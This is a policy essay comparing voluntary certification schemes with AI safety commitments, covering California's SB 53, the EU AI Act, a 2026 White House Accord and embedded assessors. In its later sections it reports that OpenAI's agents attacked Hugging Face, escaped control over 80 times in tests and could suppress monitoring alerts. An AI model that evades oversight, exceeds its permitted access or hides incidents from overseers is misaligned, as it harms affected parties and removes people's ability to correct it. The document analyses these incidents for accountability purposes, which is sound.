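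| Forest Stewardship Council | A small share of the world's forests | Forest company | Annual audits | Suspension | Varies by country | Buyers who want the label |
| SA8000 | Factories that apply | Factory | Audits, in Karachi by a subcontractor | Loss of certificate | Local safety law, which failed in Karachi | Orders from foreign brands |
| Bangladesh Accord | Over 200 companies, about 1,600 factories | Brands, jointly | Engineers' inspections, published | Lost orders for factories, arbitration for brands | Binding contract | The contract, and fear of another disaster |
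| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Over 40% of world banking assets | Nobody | No certification of lending | Loss of membership | None | Reputation |

Wide coverage helps by leaving fewer companies outside to undercut the careful ones. In Bangladesh, it also kept factories from avoiding repairs by switching to another brand that had signed. But the banks' alliance had the widest coverage of any program here and collapsed the fastest. An alliance of competitors with so much of a market looks like a cartel to hostile politicians, and when a few large members leave, those that remain become more conspicuous.

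Who pays the assessor matters because an assessor may go easy on a client that could hire someone else. The Accord avoided this by having brands pay for factory inspections. Under Energy Star, the brand owner still pays the certifier, but the certifier needs the government's recognition and decides which products to test. Karachi had neither protection. It is therefore a warning sign when a company pays its own auditor, though judging by Energy Star, other rules can make up for it.

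How much verification deters cheating depends on the chance of getting caught, which a short calculation can illustrate. Suppose a manufacturer sells a model that falls short of the Energy Star standard, and certifiers choose products at random. If they test 5% of products a year, the chance that they test this one within five years is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%.

If they test 20% a year, the chance of catching a cheater within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the gain. At the lower rate the loss has to be at least 4.4 times the gain, but at the higher rate only 1.5 times. A program can therefore make up for infrequent tests with heavier penalties. But when a factory knows the date of the audit and can hide the problem for a day, the chance is close to zero and no realistic penalty is large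 enough.

Sanctions worked best when someone outside the program had a reason to carry them out. IOI lost major customers, and a refrigerator that loses its Energy Star label may no longer qualify for a rebate. Few bank customers had asked their bank to join the climate alliance, so they had little reason to penalize it for leaving.

The law can be used to punish people who use a label without earning it. The US government owns the Energy Star mark, and EPA (2011) warned that unauthorized use could lead to federal enforcement. The Accord's contract went further by stopping brands from quietly dropping their own obligations. But the law can also be used against a voluntary program, as when politicians threatened the banks with antitrust claims.

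Audits and penalties make membership more expensive, so a program can impose them without driving members away only if those members would lose something valuable by leaving. Stricter checks would have made the banks' promises more believable, but they would also have given nervous banks another reason to leave.

### How much the pattern can bear

Of the six programs, those with committed buyers kept going and the one without them closed. This is weak evidence that buyers made the difference, because six is a small sample and people know about these programs because something dramatic happened to them. A scheme that lost its members quietly, or caught every cheat before a scandal, would be much less likely to be noticed. A fairer test would be to list every program that existed in a given year, record their rules, and follow them all for a decade or two.

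The features also tend to occur together. Energy Star has outside testing, a government-owned label, and buyers who want the label, and any of these might explain why it survived. Programs in strong demand can more easily impose strict rules, so strict rules may partly result from a program's success rather than cause it.

Politics is another rival explanation. The Trump administration was hostile to both Energy Star and the goals of the banks' alliance, but only Energy Star survived. Energy Star had better verification, but that may not have been decisive. It helps companies sell products, while the alliance asked banks to turn some business away. Congress could also keep Energy Star funded because it is a federal program. Nothing similar protected the alliance, which any bank could leave on its own.

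Comparisons within a single program are more convincing because fewer other things differ. GAO got fake products past self-certification but not past the firm that Energy Star had chosen. Buyers dropped IOI when it lost its certificate and stayed away when it got the certificate back after promising to improve. The first case suggests that independent checks affect what gets certified and the second that they affect what customers believe, but neither shows that they help a program survive.

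A scheme that survives by enforcing its rules can look the same as one that survives by weakening them if you only count members or check whether the website is still up. Energy Star became stricter after its embarrassment. It required certification and, according to GAO (2011), planned to review its standards for every existing product type by 2013. The asset managers' initiative survived by dropping its central commitment. The palm oil roundtable falls somewhere between them, since it imposed a costly penalty and then lifted it based on a plan.

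A practical test of a certification program is whether any member has lost something it wanted to keep. Energy Star disqualified 74 models in 2023, and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil suspended the certification of IOI, a palm oil company. If no member has ever lost anything, the members may be unusually honest, but it is more likely that nobody has checked or that the rules require only what members were already doing.

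## Which of these protections AI pledges now have

No AI company seems to have lost anything yet for breaking a safety pledge, although California is suing OpenAI partly over what the company told the public about its testing. The rules around these pledges have changed a good deal since 2023, when embarrassment was about the only penalty for breaking one. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that build on the companies' own safety policies. Some companies have also agreed to let outsiders check their work, though the terms vary a lot.

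### How a law can enforce a company's own policy

A legislature that can't say exactly what safe AI development requires can make each company write its own rules and then penalize it for breaking them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this in four steps:

1. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it will prevent catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people.
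2. It must follow that framework. As Fortune (2026) put it, the company's own safety commitments become legally binding.
3. It may not make misleading statements about those risks or about whether it is following the framework.
4. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 doesn't say how strict the framework has to be. Even if it had covered Anthropic's promise to pause, the company could still have dropped the promise in February as it did, by publishing a new text and explaining the change. The law would only have stopped Anthropic from ignoring the promise while leaving it on its website.

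It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the promise. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. A company can put what it is sure it can do in the enforceable document and its more ambitious intentions in another. The ban on misleading statements may still apply to the second document, but the company probably has no legal duty to follow it, so the best-known pledges may have the least legal force.

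*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, defends the law's general approach. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check, which should help lawmakers write better rules later. Singer and colleagues also think California needs stronger outside assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

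| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that earn over $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar large developers, from January 2027 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | Summaries where necessary, with full documents going to regulators |
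| What counts as a breach | Failing to publish or follow the framework, misleading statements, unreported serious incidents | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Breaking the AI Act itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show this in some other way. A company that leaves the code still has to meet the Act's requirements, whereas a bank that left the climate alliance was immediately free of its rules. Signatories are also expected to get outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions, including one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

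European fines could also be far larger. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But the European Commission has been able to fine these companies only since August 2026. Signatories that change their frameworks must send the new version to the Commission within days, which helps regulators more than it helps the public.

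The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first big test of California's SB 53, but the law didn't cover it, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's incident rules mostly concern events that kill or injure people. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his broader bill, called the narrowing a mistake. A month after the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

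### California's case against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least twice. In February it said OpenAI had released a model with a "high" cybersecurity risk without following its own safety framework. In September it said the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so watchdogs can't sue under it. Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty.

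California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on much older law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes on its title page. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later.

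This kind of consumer-law claim depends on a false statement. A company that sincerely promises to pause and later announces that it has changed its mind may never have lied, but one that describes constant oversight while its agents operate unsupervised on the internet probably has. Companies therefore face more risk under consumer law for quietly breaching a pledge than for openly revising it. The reverse happened with corporate climate targets, where companies that missed a target and said nothing usually escaped notice.

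California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents once for each defendant would make the penalty $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while counting a million misled Californians the same way would make it $5 billion. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and those orders could matter more than the penalties.

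The state says OpenAI admitted during the investigation that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, Xinhua reports, about three times the 27 cases it had made public. OpenAI hasn't lost the case, and a court may reject the state's account of what the incidents mean. But an official who can issue a subpoena, as Bonta's office did on 30 September, is more likely to learn of undisclosed incidents than someone who reads company reports.

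The lawsuit may also lead companies to publish less if they expect prosecutors to quote their disclosures against them. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI points to its published reports as evidence of good faith. The risk that companies will publish less is an argument for making this kind of disclosure compulsory.

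Other officials have taken similar steps. The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. A coalition of attorneys general has demanded information about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Officials can also bargain for promises. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Bonta's office negotiated concessions that it said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). That phrase is too vague to enforce easily, but a company would probably be more reluctant to abandon a promise to an official who can sue it.

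### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's own board review the findings. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

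Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The administration seems to have intended this, since the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

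The Accord's coverage is incomplete. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), which also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues ranked both among the six companies that had best fulfilled those commitments. SpaceX did sign the Accord, though its AI business, xAI, had not signed the 2023 commitments.

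The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

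Each company will therefore hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. That might help if the auditor pushes for strict standards, but the company writes them and could choose ones it already meets. Responsible Care's compulsory audits had the same weakness.

The published terms set no penalty for a company that hires no auditor by the deadline, and no date by which the auditor must finish. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public check the results, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing. The new deadlines make the Accord more precise, but its published terms don't require a company to name its auditor or publish what the auditor finds.

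The administration's separate framework for reviewing advanced models was even harder for the public to check. It was still confidential in September, when advocates sent the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord requires. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

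In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The METR staff may learn as much as bank examiners do, but bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't dismiss them. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep their assessors. Either company could presumably end or decline to renew an arrangement, which gives assessors who want to stay a reason to be tactful. Outsiders would probably notice if METR left, so the companies also have some reason to tolerate criticism.

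Redactions are harder to judge, because a reader can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a password or the main finding. Anthropic's revised policy partly addresses this for its own Risk Reports by requiring an independent reviewer, in some cases, to say whether the redactions change a report's conclusions. According to Williams and Freund, this applies only if Anthropic decides that it has redacted the report significantly and the model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security. Including a similar statement in every METR report on Anthropic or OpenAI would be a small burden for the companies.

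Anthropic's policy also provides for a yearly outside check on whether the company has followed its main procedures. This check can catch a late report, but it can't show that the safeguards described in the report work. Anthropic argued in February that broader outside review wasn't feasible because no well-established organizations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them. By October the company had found six people at METR it trusted with extensive access, which suggests that Williams and Freund were right, or at least that the shortage was easing.

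People with the necessary knowledge are still scarce, and AI companies hire many of them. One *Trust but Verify* writer now works at Anthropic, one of its advisers works at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. METR has a role at both companies, so if it missed a serious problem at one, people would have reason to doubt its reports on the other.

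| Feature | White House Accord | Anthropic's policy | Assessor agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Six companies, without Microsoft or Amazon | One company | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Outside verification | Auditor due by 31 December, with no date to finish | Yearly check of procedures, and review of some Risk Reports | Access to staff and systems, with redactions |
| Sanction | None announced | Embarrassment | A critical report, or the assessors' departure |
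| Legal backstop | Consumer law, if a company misleads the public | Consumer law, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements | Probably only the contract |
| Public notice of a change | No known requirement | Anthropic publishes each version and lists what changed | Depends on what the company and assessors choose to announce |

### How far the older evidence carries over

The older findings about who notices a defection and whom they blame should apply to AI reasonably well. Outsiders can't easily judge an AI company. The president told reporters that the models were "very complex" and hard for anyone from outside to get into. The companies also invite people to judge them as a group. Nvidia's chief executive said after the White House meeting that developers were "moving together as one". *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that when California sued OpenAI,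 the company replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That may be true, and anyone who believes it has reason to worry about the other labs too.

The AI industry's small size makes it resemble nuclear power more than chemicals. A handful of chief executives can compare results in one room, as the nuclear operators do, and would notice at once if someone stopped taking part. But American nuclear operators had little reason to compete on safety spending, while AI companies are racing one another. Some companies have still held back despite this competition. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the Accord, and Anthropic paused general releases of advanced models in November. But each company could reverse its decision, and a long pause while competitors continued would be a much harder test of restraint.

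Findings about which rules improve conduct apply less well to AI, partly because AI standards go out of date quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the work of a House task force on AI that had reported less than two years earlier. Prakash and Potoski's advice to make a program's rules hard to change therefore has a serious drawback in AI, where a safeguard may become useless within months. Requiring a company to announce and explain every change, as SB 53 does, offers protection while making outdated safeguards easier to replace.

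There is also no agreed way to measure compliance. An AI auditor has to decide what counts as adequate monitoring before judging whether a company has it, and two competent auditors could disagree. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a reason for caution about certification, which made no detectable difference there even though researchers could count the industry's emissions and accidents.

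The most worrying difference is that the first AI catastrophe might be so severe that nobody could improve the program afterward. Industries changed their rules after the disasters at Bhopal, Three Mile Island and Rana Plaza, and Barnett and King could study 92 chemical accidents because none of them destroyed the industry or the country. Companies and regulators could learn from smaller AI failures instead, and the 80 incidents at OpenAI would be a good start. But they can't learn from the incidents that OpenAI kept to itself.

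### If a company misses the audit deadline

If one of the six companies reached 1 January without an auditor, its executives would know, and the White House could find out by asking. METR staff inside Anthropic or OpenAI might hear about a lapse there, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have announced no comparable arrangement. The public would depend on journalists. A reporter could ask all six companies in an afternoon whether they had an auditor by the published date, so exposure is far more likely than it was for climate targets. The company could still say it was finalizing a contract, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was refusing to hire an auditor.

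Several people could act, but only the White House could act on the missed date alone:

- The White House could name the company or make its dealings with the government harder. It has leverage, since export controls forced two Anthropic models offline in June, but it would be punishing a company for breaking a promise it has always called voluntary.
- California's attorney general could sue if the company had falsely claimed to have an auditor. If the company had written the audit into its SB 53 framework, missing it could also break that law.
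- Investors might have a claim if the company had misled them about the audit. This matters most to Anthropic, which has published a prospectus for selling shares to the public.
- Business customers could take their money elsewhere, as IOI's customers did. But nobody would have suspended a certificate to prompt them, and few of them have promised their own customers audited AI.

A delay of a few weeks would probably do almost no harm to the company's standing with the public, which barely followed larger events. Officials might react more. In a 2016 experiment with officials by Malhotra and colleagues, full participation lowered support for regulation by 13 or 14 points. By interpolation, about 7 of those points would return if participation fell from six of six companies to five. If officials also count Microsoft and Amazon as part of the industry, participation started at six of eight,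 and losing one more company would restore only 2 or 3 points. Both estimates assume that officials believed in the program before the delay.

An open refusal would endanger the Accord more than a late contract would. When large American banks left their climate alliance, others followed, and loosening the alliance's rules didn't bring them back. But the banks left to escape political pressure, whereas an AI company that left the Accord would be defying a president who wants it to stay.

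A company that dislikes the audit has the easier option of hiring a lenient auditor by the deadline, which would avoid headlines about a broken promise. Unless someone publishes the auditor's name, instructions and findings, outsiders can't tell that company from one that hired a strict auditor.
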